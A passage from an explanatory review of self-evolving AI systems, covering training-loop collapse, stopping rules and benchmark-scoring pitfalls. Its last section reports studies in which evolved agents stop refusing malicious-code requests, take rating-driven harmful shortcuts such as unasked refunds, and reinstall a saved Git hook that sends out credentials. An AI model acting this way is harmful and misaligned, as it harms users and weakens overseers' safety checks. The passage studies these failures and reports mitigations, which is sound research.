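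Rare constructions, such as rhetorical questions and sentences like "It was John who left", disappeared first, while plain statements survived. By the tenth generation, the rarest quarter of constructions had kept 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter.

Guo and colleagues then tried keeping only 70% of the passages in each generation. When they chose these at random, structure ended at 0.33, about the same as with no filter. When a larger model chose the passages that best supported tasks such as answering questions and writing summaries, structure ended at 0.48. Random filtering fails, according to Bakshi and Chakraborty's model, because it makes the sample smaller without changing its composition. Irregular verb forms still declined by 15% with the task-based filter, compared with 43% with no filter.

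Something similar happens in most of the loops described so far, even though they reinforce particular answers, whereas these models imitated whole passages. In Wang and colleagues' basic loop, the average number of different correct solutions among eight attempts at a problem fell from 2.6 at the peak to 1.4 at round 15. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 75% to 56%, so the solver was losing abilities and not just becoming more consistent.

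### What more compute bought on StudyBench

*StudyBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 11 physics textbooks to test whether running the loop for longer gets past a plateau. A method can learn from the books in any way, and is then evaluated on two sets of problems. The Application Set has 88 hard exercises from the same books, removed from the training material. The Transfer Set has 90 olympiad problems, which test whether the model can use the physics in unfamiliar situations.

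One experiment tracked five methods on Qwen3-8B as computing time grew. Each score is the share of exercise parts in the Application Set that the model solved at least once in eight attempts. The untrained model scored about 29%.

| Method | What it does | GPU-hours | Course of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonito | Trains on questions and answers drawn from the books | 8 | Stays between 24% and 30% |
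| ACE | Builds a playbook | 63 | About 40% after 8.5 hours, then 38–41% |
| Intuitor | Rewards answers the model is certain of | 106 | About 42% after 75 hours, then 38% |
| GEPA | Rewrites the model's instructions | 113 | 44% after 31 hours, then flat |
| R-Zero | Trains on problems it writes itself | 614 | About 42% after 495 hours, then 39% |

The most expensive method did not achieve the highest score, and three quarters of GEPA's computing time brought no improvement. The late declines are less certain. R-Zero's score fell from 42% to 39%, but when Chen and colleagues repeated its final evaluation, the scores had a standard deviation of 5.3 points. R-Zero also took four fifths of its time to peak, so it did not level off early. Only ACE had three separate training runs.

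On the olympiad problems, Chen and colleagues measured how much the books could have taught the model. They kept only problems that Qwen3-8B failed in all eight attempts but solved at least once when given hints based on the textbooks. A stronger model wrote the hints, which listed the concepts and formulas to use, in order, without giving the answer. The untrained model therefore scores 0% alone and 100% with hints, a difference they call the Guidance Gap. GEPA, the strongest method, reached 7.0% without hints, so it closed about 7% of the gap. R-Zero closed 4%.

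The 100% is a generous ceiling, because the hint writer had seen the solution and Chen and colleagues selected the problems on which its hints worked. With hints from a different model, Qwen3-8B solved 62% of the same problems, and GEPA's 7.0% is about a ninth of that. The starting score of zero also comes from the selection, so the unchanged model might solve a few problems if it tried again. Either way, the model failed without hints on most of the problems it could solve with them.

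Better labels alone would not have closed the gap, since ordinary GRPO with the textbooks' own answers reached only 4.1%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the obstacle is the methods, not the data or the compute. Their evidence on compute is narrower than this conclusion, because they tracked the five methods over time only on the textbook exercises.

### Measuring whether a round adds anything new

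Wang and colleagues propose a warning sign that needs no answer key. They call it learnable information gain, and it measures how far a round's questions and answers differ from those of the round before. The calculation has three steps:

1. Train a small language model, with 160 million weights, on all the text from the previous round.
2. Measure how hard that small model finds it to predict the text of each round. The measure is the average negative log-probability per token, written $\bar{\ell}$, which is higher for less predictable text.
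3. Subtract the previous round's figure from the new one:

$$C_t = \bar{\ell}(D_t) - \bar{\ell}(D_{t-1})$$

$D_t$ is the text from round $t$. Suppose the small model averages 1.2 on the old text and 1.5 on the new. The gain is 0.3, so the new round contains patterns that the old one did not. If both averages are 1.2, the gain is zero.

If the small model fitted the old text perfectly, the gain would have two parts:

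$$C_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t \,\|\, p_{t-1}) + \left[H(p_t) - H(p_{t-1})\right]$$

The first part measures how far the distribution of text has moved, and the second measures the change in its entropy, or variety. A gain of zero can therefore mean that nothing changed or that the text changed but became less varied, and both are reasons for concern.

The theory predicts that accuracy rises while the gain is positive, levels off as the gain nears zero, and falls if training continues, because further training then reinforces outputs the model already tends to produce. In all six methods, the gain dropped below a tenth of its first-round value between one and four rounds before accuracy peaked. The drop also came one round before the peak with a Llama model and on a programming task. However, when the loop switched from maths to programming, a small model trained on the maths text signalled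 the drop two rounds late. Retraining it on the first programming round fixed the delay.

Wang and colleagues' remedy, ATRI, uses the gain in two ways. Within a round, it multiplies each sample's advantage by how much harder that sample is to predict than the previous round's average, and ignores easier samples. It also ends training once the gain has stayed below the threshold for two rounds. On seven maths tests, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 53.6 with ATRI, compared with 52.6 with R-Diverse and 48.9 with R-Zero. Without either part of ATRI, the score was 50.2. The stopping rule alone raised it to 52.5 and reweighting alone to 51.3, so the stopping rule accounted for most of the improvement. Continuing training with selected problems from outside the loop added another 2.1 points.

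Information gain measures novelty, not correctness, so it may rise when a questioner starts asking how many litres of water are in a lake, because the text is new. Accuracy on a small held-out test set with true answers is a slightly better guide. Across the six methods, the checkpoint from round 15 averaged 39.0%, compared with 46.3% when stopping by information gain, 47.0% when stopping by held-out accuracy, and 47.2% for the best possible choice. Information gain is most useful when true answers are scarce, or as an easy-to-compute second signal.

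### Three cycles without a plateau

With VQS, Qwen3-VL-2B kept improving over three cycles. Its average gain rose from 3.18 points after the first cycle to 3.41 after the second and 3.84 after the third. Each new cycle used the same images, but the templates produced new questions about them, which Heakl and colleagues mixed with the earlier ones.

They chose the training questions by how often the current solver got them right. If $s$ is the share of correct answers in eight attempts, a question's weight is

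$$w(s) = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{s-0.5}{0.15}\right)^2\right)$$

A question with four correct answers gets a weight of 1, one with five gets 0.5, and one with six gets 0.06. The solver therefore keeps moving to questions at the edge of its ability. Unlike in VisPlay, a question can have a reliable label even when the solver's answers to it disagree, because the label doesn't depend on a vote.

The hand-written templates probably explain much of the difference from the other loops, because they add knowledge that the solver's votes do not. After three cycles, scores had risen most on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, by 5.9 points, compared with 2.6 on perception benchmarks.

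This is still limited evidence for running many rounds. More than four fifths of the total gain came from the first cycle. Heakl and colleagues note that the third cycle added more than the second (0.43 points versus 0.23), but a difference that small could be noise. One benchmark, MMStar, peaked after the first cycle. The methods in the first table peaked between rounds 4 and 9, so three cycles may be too few to show a decline.

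### A stopping procedure

A builder can prepare for a decline without knowing when it will come:

1. **Set aside questions with true answers.** Neither role should ever train on them, and they should cover every kind of task that matters. With 500 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2 points, so a one-point rise is no reason to continue. Keep a second set for the final result, because the best of many checkpoints will look slightly better than it is.
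2. **Log label accuracy every round.** Have people check a random sample of the labels that passed the gate. A sample of 200 gives a standard error of about 3 points when 70% are correct. Record the share of new tasks that the gate admits, and how many problems the solver gets right at least once in eight attempts.
3. **Save checkpoints during rounds as well as after them.** In Lin's runs, the fall typically began around step 17 of a 20-step round, too late for a check at the end to prevent it. Save the questioner, the solver and the stored tasks together, since a restored solver would otherwise train on the same bad data.
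4. **Fix the rule for going back in advance.** A reasonable default is to stop after two rounds without a new best score and return to the best checkpoint. Stop sooner if label accuracy falls below a chosen limit or one kind of task clearly gets worse, even if the average holds.

Lin tested whether it matters where training resumes. A new 20-step run from the checkpoint at step 50, the peak, ended with a success rate of 81%, while one from step 150, after the collapse, ended at zero. These are single runs, and their averages over the 20 steps were much closer, at 27% and 24%, so the final scores probably exaggerate the difference.

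Restarting from an earlier checkpoint did not reliably prevent another drop. Lin also ran ten rounds in a row, starting each from the previous round's best checkpoint and stopping it soon after the step where the previous round had peaked. With REINFORCE, the 7-billion-parameter model finished at 22%, compared with 12% without this rule. With GRPO, it finished at 17%, compared with 21% without the rule, because one of three runs collapsed in the last round. These figures are for the final checkpoint, so a builder who releases the best saved checkpoint would avoid that loss.

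Restarting the same loop from an earlier point may repeat the decline, so the builder should first fix the problem shown in the log. If label accuracy fell, the loop needs a stricter gate or a better source of answers. If almost nothing new passes the gate, the loop needs new images, documents or templates. If the solver succeeds on fewer problems in eight attempts while its single-attempt score holds steady, it is losing variety, and new human-made examples are the safer addition. If none of these fixes is available, the builder should keep the best saved checkpoint.

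## Measuring whether the system improved

A benchmark score can rise because the solver has become better at reading images, or only because it has learned to put its answer where the scoring software looks for it. The solver might also have gained as much from any extra training, without a questioner that learns. VisPlay is a good test case because the paper reports every benchmark score and two other teams have since re-run its method.

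He and colleagues tested the solver on MMMU and six other benchmarks. MM-Vet and RealWorldQA test general image understanding, VisNumBench tests how well a model judges quantities, and MathVerse and MATH-Vision test maths with diagrams. HallusionBench uses yes/no questions to detect when a model misdescribes an image. After three rounds, the reported average rose from 30.61 to 47.27 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, from 40.41 to 48.61 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and from 43.56 to 45.69 for MiMo-VL-7B. The preprint and the CVPR version give the same scores.

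### How the averages were calculated

He and colleagues don't explain how they calculated these averages, and no single method reproduces all of them. A plain mean counts every benchmark equally. A weighted mean counts every question equally, so large benchmarks matter more. The published percentages fit benchmarks of between 218 and 3,940 questions, 11,684 in total, which makes it possible to calculate both:

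| Model | Version | Published average | Plain mean | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Base model | 30.61 | 30.2 | 26.5 |
| | Untrained questioner | 33.77 | 39.4 | 33.8 |
| | VisPlay, round 3 | 47.27 | 48.8 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Base model | 40.41 | 40.4 | 34.7 |
| | Untrained questioner | 38.33 | 46.1 | 38.3 |
| | VisPlay, round 3 | 48.61 | 49.9 | 42.4 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | Base model | 43.56 | 52.4 | 43.6 |
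| | Untrained questioner | 39.63 | 45.8 | 39.6 |
| | VisPlay, round 3 | 45.69 | 51.3 | 45.7 |

The published averages for MiMo are weighted means, while the published average for the 7B base model is a plain mean. The third-round averages for the two Qwen models match neither type of mean, but both models improve by a wide margin with either one.

Whether MiMo improved depends on which mean is used. Its weighted mean rose by 2.1 points, but its plain mean fell from 52.4 to 51.3. Scores rose on VisNumBench, MathVerse and MATH-Vision, which together contain about three quarters of the questions, and fell on the other four benchmarks. The largest fall was on HallusionBench, from 87.2 to 74.6. Reporting that MiMo got better at maths and quantities and worse at other things is more accurate than reporting either average alone.

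VisPlay also includes a control that trains the solver on questions from an untrained questioner. When all scores are averaged the same way, whether by a plain or a weighted mean, the control achieves roughly half of VisPlay's total gain on both Qwen models. The published averages suggest that it made the 7B Qwen model worse (40.41 to 38.33) because the first figure is a plain mean and the second a weighted one. On MiMo, the control did lower the scores, and the full VisPlay method avoided most of that loss.

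The VisPlay paper doesn't report how long the control was trained. If the control was trained for three rounds, VisPlay beat it on the 7B model, with an unweighted mean score of 49.9 against 46.1. If it was trained for only one, the fair comparison is with VisPlay's first round, which scored 44.0, below the control's 46.1.

The 7B model's plain mean was 44.0 after the first round, 41.0 after the second and 49.9 after the third. The third round raised it by almost 9 points with only ten training steps per role. Without repeated runs, it is impossible to tell how much of the final score depends on stopping at a good moment.

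### Base scores below guessing

The 3B model's HallusionBench score rose from 32.8 to 90.5, which accounts for 44% of its total gain across the seven benchmarks. Its unweighted mean on the other six still rose from 29.8 to 41.9.

The starting score of 32.8% is suspiciously low, because always giving the more common answer on a yes/no test scores at least 50%. The model was probably losing points for something other than poor visual perception, and may often have failed to give an answer that the scoring procedure could use. Its score rose to 91.8% after the first round of 20 training steps, which would be easier to explain if it were learning to answer in a usable format. But format can't be the whole explanation, because the same model scored only 67.4% after training on human labels, which should also have taught it the format.

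MMMU has the same problem. He and colleagues describe its questions as having four choices, so guessing should score about 25%, but they measured 19.95% for the 3B base model and 23.10% for the 7B base model. Xu and colleagues, who developed RISE, measured 49.71% for the same 7B model. Both teams' percentages are consistent with a set of 857 questions, so the gap probably isn't due to using different questions.

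Part of *VisPlay*'s 15-point gain on MMMU may come from better formatting. Under the solver's instructions, which appear in the supplement, a response without a final answer in a marked box counts as incorrect. If He and colleagues tested the base model under this rule, it would have lost points for correct answers outside the box, and training would have taught it to put them inside.

After training, the 7B model scored 38.3% on MMMU, 11 points below the score Xu and colleagues measured before any training. Training on human labels raised it only to 39.8%. So something in the evaluation seems to have lowered the trained models' scores as well. The two teams' base scores also differ by about 7 points on MM-Vet and MathVerse, but by less than 1 on RealWorldQA and MATH-Vision.

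A builder can test for this problem by reading a sample of the responses marked wrong and counting those that contain the right answer in an unexpected form. The builder can also train a control model that is rewarded only for using the correct format. If the control improves as much as the self-evolving system, the system has learned nothing else that the benchmark can measure.

### The comparison with human labels

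He and colleagues also trained the two Qwen models with ordinary GRPO on the human-written questions and answers that came with the images. They report that the 3B model averaged 47.1 with human labels and 47.3 with VisPlay, while the 7B model averaged 50.7 with human labels and 48.6 with VisPlay. They conclude that VisPlay is competitive with human supervision.

The human-label averages are plain means. Averaged the same way, VisPlay scores 48.8 with the 3B model, 1.8 points above human labels, and 49.9 with the 7B model, 0.8 points below. These results depend largely on HallusionBench. Without it, human labels lead by 1.8 points with the 3B model and by 5.2 with the 7B model. The largest difference is on MathVerse, where the 7B model scored 53.2 with human labels and 39.1 with VisPlay.

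He et al. note that this comparison is not a strict ablation because they did not match the amount of training. The human-label model trained for one pass through the data, while VisPlay ran for three rounds. The comparison shows that self-written questions can produce a useful training signal, but it is weaker evidence that they can replace human labels, particularly for maths.

### What other teams found when they ran VisPlay

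Xu and colleagues re-ran VisPlay on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Five of their benchmarks also appear in the original paper:

| Benchmark | Gain reported by He and colleagues | Gain in the re-run |
|---|---|---|
| MMMU | +15.2 | +3.4 |
| MM-Vet | +1.4 | +4.6 |
| RealWorldQA | +12.2 | +2.0 |
| MathVerse | +5.4 | +2.6 |
| MATH-Vision | +7.1 | −0.4 |

In the re-run, the gains on the other two benchmarks, ChartQA and MathVista, were 2.0 and 1.8 points. The unweighted average gain over these seven benchmarks was 2.3 points, compared with 4.2 for RISE.

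The re-run probably did not use VisPlay's own code, because its gains are identical to those of the RISE variant with long turns and no supervisor after 60 steps. That variant alternates the roles as VisPlay does, but it uses RISE's settings, and its reward has no penalty for near-duplicate questions. It also trained for longer than the original VisPlay. The re-run is therefore better evidence about VisPlay's general approach than about its exact recipe.

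Heakl and colleagues compared VisPlay with VQS, their own method, and four others on the newer Qwen3-VL models. The figures are average changes over ten benchmarks:

| Method | 2B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisPlay | +0.26 | −0.23 | +0.21 |
| EvoLMM | +0.32 | +0.19 | +0.28 |
| iReasoner | +0.45 | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| Vision-Zero | +0.78 | +0.49 | +0.65 |
| VISE | +1.01 | +1.04 | +0.66 |
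| VQS | +3.18 | +2.32 | +2.43 |

Both teams propose rival methods, so they had more reason to find good settings for their own than for VisPlay. The newer models may also have less to gain from VisPlay. Still, the two teams worked separately, and both found much smaller gains than the original paper reported. These results suggest that VisPlay would add perhaps two points on a model like Qwen2.5-VL-7B and close to nothing on Qwen3-VL.

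### The same checks applied to VQS

Most of VQS's gain also comes from a few benchmarks. For the 4B model, MMMU accounts for 41% of the gain summed across benchmarks, and MMMU and ScienceQA together account for about two thirds. Without MMMU, the model's average gain falls from 2.3 points to 1.5, still twice that of VISE, the strongest competing method, on the same nine benchmarks.

The base score on MMMU is also uncertain. Heakl and colleagues measured 50.12 for the untrained 8B model, while Xu and colleagues measured 55.31. VQS raised the score to 57.56, a gain of 7.4 points over the lower base score and 2.3 over the higher one. VQS also gives a small part of its reward for correct formatting, so better formatting may explain some of the gain.

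Heakl and colleagues also tried VQS on three models from other families. The average score rose by 1.77 points on Gemma3-12B, 1.51 on InternVL3-8B and 1.84 on Llama-3.2-11B, with small or moderate gains on every benchmark. This makes it less likely that VQS merely corrects a quirk of Qwen models. The largest of these models has 12 billion weights, so the tests don't show what such methods would add to a frontier model.

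A model that barely changed can have almost the same average score as one that fixed many answers and broke almost as many. Heakl and colleagues therefore compared each trained model with its base model answer by answer. VQS changed 7.8% of the benchmark answers at 2B, 5.6% at 4B and 4.9% at 8B. If these percentages and the average scores weight the benchmarks the same way, the 3.18-point gain at 2B means at most about 5.5% of answers went from wrong to right and at most about 2.3% from right to wrong.

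Comparing answers in pairs also gives a smaller margin of error. If training fixes $f$ answers out of $n$ and breaks $b$, then

$$\text{gain} = \frac{f-b}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{f + b - \frac{(f-b)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose training fixes 55 answers out of 1,000 and breaks 23. The gain is 3.2 points with a standard error of 0.9, so it is probably real. Treating the scores before and after training as independent would give a standard error of about 2.2 points, making the same gain hard to distinguish from noise. Both standard errors account only for the choice of test questions, not for how much the result would vary if training were repeated from the start.

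### New ability or more reliable answers

Even a real gain can mean two different things. The solver may have learned to answer questions that were previously beyond it, or it may give correct answers more often to questions it could already sometimes answer. To tell these apart, researchers use pass@$k$, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

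$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems, and training makes the solver better at one but unable to solve the other:

| | Problem A | Problem B | Average, one attempt | Average, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 5% | 17.5% | 99.7% |
| After training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

The trained solver looks more than twice as good as the base model when each gets one attempt, but with 100 attempts the base model solves both problems almost every time, while the trained solver can solve only one.

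*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with known answers did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On the Minerva maths benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its trained version did. In another run, training raised one-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share that the model solved at least once in 256 attempts.

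The same happened with images. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on geometry problems and tested it on MathVista and MATH-Vision, after removing multiple-choice questions because a model can guess the answers. They also read the reasoning behind correct answers to eight of the hardest problems. Both the base and the trained model had at least one sound solution for seven of the eight, so luck does not explain most of the successes. The pattern also held for programming, where passing every test by guessing is nearly impossible.

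A loss of variety explains only part of this. When Yue and colleagues made the trained model's answers more random, to match the base model's variety, it solved slightly more problems but still fewer than the base model. Training on a stronger model's solutions did let the model solve problems it couldn't solve before, because those solutions contained reasoning that the model did not already produce.

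Yue and colleagues leave open whether much longer training would change the result. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) disputes their general conclusion, arguing that reinforcement learning with a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. In principle, many small updates could make a very rare answer common, as long as the solver sometimes earns a reward along the way. The 2025 result is therefore best read as describing the training methods tested, not a fixed limit on reinforcement learning.

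For VisPlay, greater reliability is the more likely explanation, because its labels come from the solver's own most common answers. Xu and colleagues describe this kind of training as self-distillation, in which the solver learns to give in one attempt the answer it would have chosen by vote. VQS doesn't depend on a vote, but its difficulty filter removes questions that the solver always fails, so it too mostly strengthens answers the solver can already give some of the time.

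Greater reliability is still valuable, since users usually see only one answer. But a builder can also get it without training, by having the base model answer ten times and taking a vote. If the trained solver's single answers are no more accurate than that vote, training has reduced the compute needed to answer a question without raising accuracy above what the base model could already reach. The main results of VisPlay, RISE and VQS don't include this comparison.

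### Measuring improvement in agents

An agent's score can rise because it learned from feedback or just because it had more attempts. *EvoPolicyGym* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that records how an agent uses a fixed number of trials. The agent writes a Python program that drives a car, makes a robot walk or finds its way through a maze, then improves the program using records of its performance. The program is the policy that acts in the environment, and the agent's own weights stay fixed.

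The agent can spend 128 episodes on each of 16 environments, split into any number of batches. It receives the results of these episodes and sometimes images from them. When the budget runs out, the benchmark's server picks the best version of the program using 16 hidden cases and scores that version on another 32. Separate cases are important because the best result among many versions is usually partly due to luck. On BipedalWalker, a walking task, GPT-5.5's best validation score was 271, but the selected program averaged 249 on the final cases.

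Wang and colleagues tested four agents, each a model combined with a coding program such as Codex or Claude Code. They ranked the agents and a random policy in every environment, with 1 for first place and 0 for last, and averaged the results:

| Agent | Average rank score | First places |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 with Codex | 0.891 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code | 0.750 | 5 |
| MiniMax-M3 with Claude Code | 0.531 | 1 |
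| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with Claude Code | 0.359 | 1 |
| Random policy | 0.109 | 0 |

A narrow win and a large one count the same in a ranking. Claude Opus 4.7 beat GPT-5.5 by 990.1 to 989.6 on the Ant task, and GPT-5.5 won by 249 to −16 on BipedalWalker. Wang and colleagues ran each agent only once per environment and did not equalise the number of tokens, so the order of the top two could change in another run.

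The difference between the stronger and weaker pairs is more convincing. In three mazes with locked doors, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored between 0.90 and 0.99, while the other two scored zero. These tasks require a program that remembers what it has seen and plans a route. Wang and colleagues separated edits that changed the program's structure from edits that only changed details such as numbers. On the mazes and a car-racing task played from images, 41% of GPT-5.5's structural edits and 48% of Claude Opus 4.7's produced a new best version. DeepSeek-V4-Pro made 132 structural edits, more than the other three agents combined, but only 3% succeeded.

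The agents performed more similarly on the other tasks, which mainly need a simple controller with well-chosen settings. Smaller edits worked especially well for GPT-5.5 on these tasks, with 61% setting a new best, compared with 38% of its structural edits. But an agent needs a workable structure before tuning helps. On BipedalWalker, only GPT-5.5 found a successful way of walking, while the others kept changing programs that never worked.

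A rising curve of the best score so far doesn't by itself prove that an agent is learning, because such a curve can never fall. If an agent wrote unrelated programs, the $n$th would be the best so far with probability $1/n$. GPT-5.5 made 79 edits on what appear to be 11 tuning tasks, or about seven per task. By luck alone, roughly a quarter of these edits would set a new best, but 47% did, which suggests that GPT-5.5 learned from the feedback. A direct test would compare the agent with a copy that has the same budget but can't see the results of its earlier attempts.

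EvoPolicyGym tests programs on new starting conditions in a familiar environment, but it doesn't test whether practice in one environment helps in another. APEX's advantage over plain transcripts shrank in that kind of transfer.

### A checklist for claims of improvement

1. Get a sound base score. Compare it with guessing and with scores that others have published for the same model, and investigate any large gap before training. Use the same instructions and scoring before and after, choose the method of averaging in advance, and report every benchmark separately.
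2. Include an untrained questioner. It should use the same images, gate and solver training as the full system, so that the difference between them comes from training the questioner. For an agent with a memory, the equivalent control is a plain record of past attempts.
3. Give every method equal compute. This includes the questioner's training and all the answers needed to produce labels. A full RISE run took about 48 hours on eight GPUs. The base model should be allowed to spend extra compute too, for example by voting over several answers.
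4. Repeat the whole run. Three runs from the same base model are a reasonable minimum, and the builder should report all of them.
5. Test on unseen tasks. Besides keeping a second set of questions for the final score, check that no test images appear in the training collection. For an agent, include tasks that it has never attempted and whose answers its memory can't contain.

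## Checking whether the system is still safe after it has changed

A model that refuses harmful requests at release may carry them out after a few rounds of self-evolution, even if it has practised only on harmless tasks. Safety tests done before release cover only the original combination of weights, instructions, memory and tools. Self-evolution changes that combination, and usually nobody checks each new training example, note or tool before the system uses it, so each changed version needs its own test.

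Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, introduced the term misevolution for self-evolution that leads to unintended or harmful behaviour. It can happen without an attacker, and developers cannot screen the training data in advance because the system has yet to write it. Shao and colleagues tested systems that change their weights, memory, tools or workflow, which is the order of steps that an agent follows. Their main results were:

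| What changed | System | Measure | Before | After | With a mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-7B | Safe answers to harmful requests | 64.0% | 59.5% | 62.8% |
| Weights | Absolute Zero, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | Refusals to write malicious code | 31.3% | 0.6% | Not tried |
| Weights | SEAgent | Unsafe actions completed | 39.5% | 55.3% | Not tried |
| Memory | SE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B | Refusals to write malicious code | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
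| Memory | AgentNet, average over several models | Harmful shortcuts taken | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Tools | Agent importing outside code, Qwen3-235B | Refusals to package malicious code | Not measured | 7.3% | 69.0% |
| Workflow | AFlow, Qwen2.5-72B | Refusals to write malicious code | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

Several of these systems had clearly improved at their tasks. SE-Agent fixed 60% of a set of software bugs after evolution, up from 46%, and AFlow's score on a programming test rose from 81.6% to 93.3%. A check based only on task scores would have approved both updates.

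### Training on harmless problems

Shao and colleagues found nothing harmful in the programs that Absolute Zero writes for its own training, yet all four Absolute Zero models they tested became less safe on every measure. On three collections of general harmful requests, the share of safe answers fell by 2.7 to 11.6 points. The smaller coding model refused 50 of 160 requests for malicious code before training and only one after. In a separate run that they tested every 10 steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps.

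They also trained the original coding model to imitate the correct solutions from this training. Its share of safe answers fell from 70.5% to 52.3%, compared with 63.5% after reinforcement learning. So training on harmless data can still make a model less safe, probably because safety training is so shallow that any strong push towards completing tasks can weaken it.

SEAgent is a vision-language model that operates a computer using screenshots and trains on increasingly difficult tasks set by another model. After this training, it followed some harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing websites it had previously avoided. Greater skill may explain part of the rise in completed unsafe actions, since SEAgent also completed far more ordinary tasks. But skill alone does not explain why the judge also found more unsafe intentions in most categories.

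Few studies have measured the safety of a vision-language model before and after self-evolution, and SEAgent is the clearest example. The benchmarks reported for VisPlay, RISE and VQS mainly test perception and reasoning, so they don't show whether those models still refuse harmful requests. Developers should test such models with both text-only harmful requests and ones that depend on an image.

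### How a record of success weakens refusals

Memory can have the same effect without any change to the weights. SE-Agent, a coding agent unrelated to SEAgent, worked through 50 software bugs over three rounds and saved the strategies it learned. With these notes in its context, it refused 87 of the 160 requests for malicious code, down from 159. Successful attacks rose from one to 33. The new prompt also included an instruction to use past experience to complete the current task, so the notes may not explain the whole change.

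In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined why this happens. They gave seven models memories built only from harmless tasks, then tested them on harmful ones. With a fixed memory of past workflows, the share of harmful tasks that the agent carried out (the attack success rate) rose in all 21 combinations of model and benchmark.

Suppose a household agent has notes on how it lit a stove and how it carried a cloth to the kitchen. A user then asks it to leave the cloth on a lit burner. The notes contain every step it needs, but none describes a situation in which it should stop. If the memory keeps only successes, it won't record a correct refusal. Lessons from failures add little protection when every past task was harmless, because those lessons also describe how to finish a task.

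A longer prompt can affect a model's behaviour in itself, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. The table gives attack success rates on BrowserART, a test of harmful browser tasks, with a memory that grew as the agent worked:

| Model | No memory | With memory | Longer prompt, no memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
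| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the memories therefore caused most of the rise. Retrieving more memories at once made the rise larger, and safety had not recovered after 800 steps. In some of the new failures, the agent had not refused the harmful task before either. It had tried and failed, and the memory only showed it the correct output format it needed to succeed. This explained 18% to 39% of the new failures on the household benchmark, depending on the model.

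When Zhao and colleagues added experience from 50 harmful tasks, records of refusals largely prevented the rise in attacks but also made the agent refuse more harmless tasks. Records of harmful tasks that the agent had completed made it less safe than harmless experience alone did.

### Shortcuts learned from ratings

Remembering which actions earned high ratings can also lead an agent to act against the interests of the people it serves. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, using AgentNet's format for storing past experience. In one, the memory linked refunds with satisfied customers, and agents often issued a refund to a customer who had only asked about the exchange policy. In a medical case where the user had been shot, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing.

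The seven models differed widely. In the one run with published counts, the judge marked 14 of GPT-5's 40 responses and 39 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's as harmful shortcuts. None of the models took such a shortcut without the memory. The researchers wrote these memories to favour the wrong action, so the rates measure how easily a biased record misleads a model, not how often agents develop such a record.

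In another simulation, a service agent built its own memory over 100 conversations. Its behaviour was stable for about 50, then deteriorated sharply by the 60th, after it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The simulated customers may have made this more likely, since one evaluator prompt in the paper calls for a high score only if the agent lies about a product. Still, a single rewarded mistake can change an agent's behaviour quickly, so a safety test every few weeks could miss the change.

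### Skills that outlast the request

Some later studies include harmful tasks in the agent's experience, as real use probably would. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) adds memory and tool misevolution to a wider set of risk tests. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) follow a harmful procedure from the task that produced it to a later, harmless task.

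In their main example, a user asks a coding agent to add a Git hook, a script that runs automatically when someone uses a code repository. The hook sends local environment files, which often contain passwords, to an outside address, and the user asks the agent to save it as the standard. Much later, the agent installs the hook again when asked for the standard hooks. Without the saved skill, the agent handles the same request safely.

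Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agents and methods for saving skills, all using MiniMax-M2.7, on 25 sequences of 21 tasks. Malicious and harmless tasks alternated in blocks of three, and the last three tasks, all harmless, ran in a new session that kept only the saved skills. Every combination saved unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into the new session. Saving skills improved performance on harmless tasks in 15 combinations but increased harm on malicious tasks in 17.

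The proposed remedy, SafeEvolve, checks a skill both when the agent saves it and when the agent retrieves it. One model marks the unsafe passages. Another can delete or narrow them but cannot add text, which limits the damage a bad repair can do. The system favours useful, low-risk skills during retrieval and retires a skill after repeated harm. On the one agent tested, SafeEvolve reduced harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but it also made the agent somewhat less useful in that session. A variant that tests each repair on harmless tasks kept usefulness within 1.3 points and reduced harm by 16.0 points.

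### Tools and workflows

Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks. The first task in each pair led the agent to write a reusable tool, such as one that unpacks archives. The second had the agent use the tool where a flaw would matter, such as on an archive built to write files outside the chosen folder. On average, 65.5% of the second tasks ended unsafely, about half because the tool was flawed and the rest because the agent used a sound tool without a necessary check. In a separate example, an agent wrote a tool that removes names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records and left in ages and postcodes that could identify patients.

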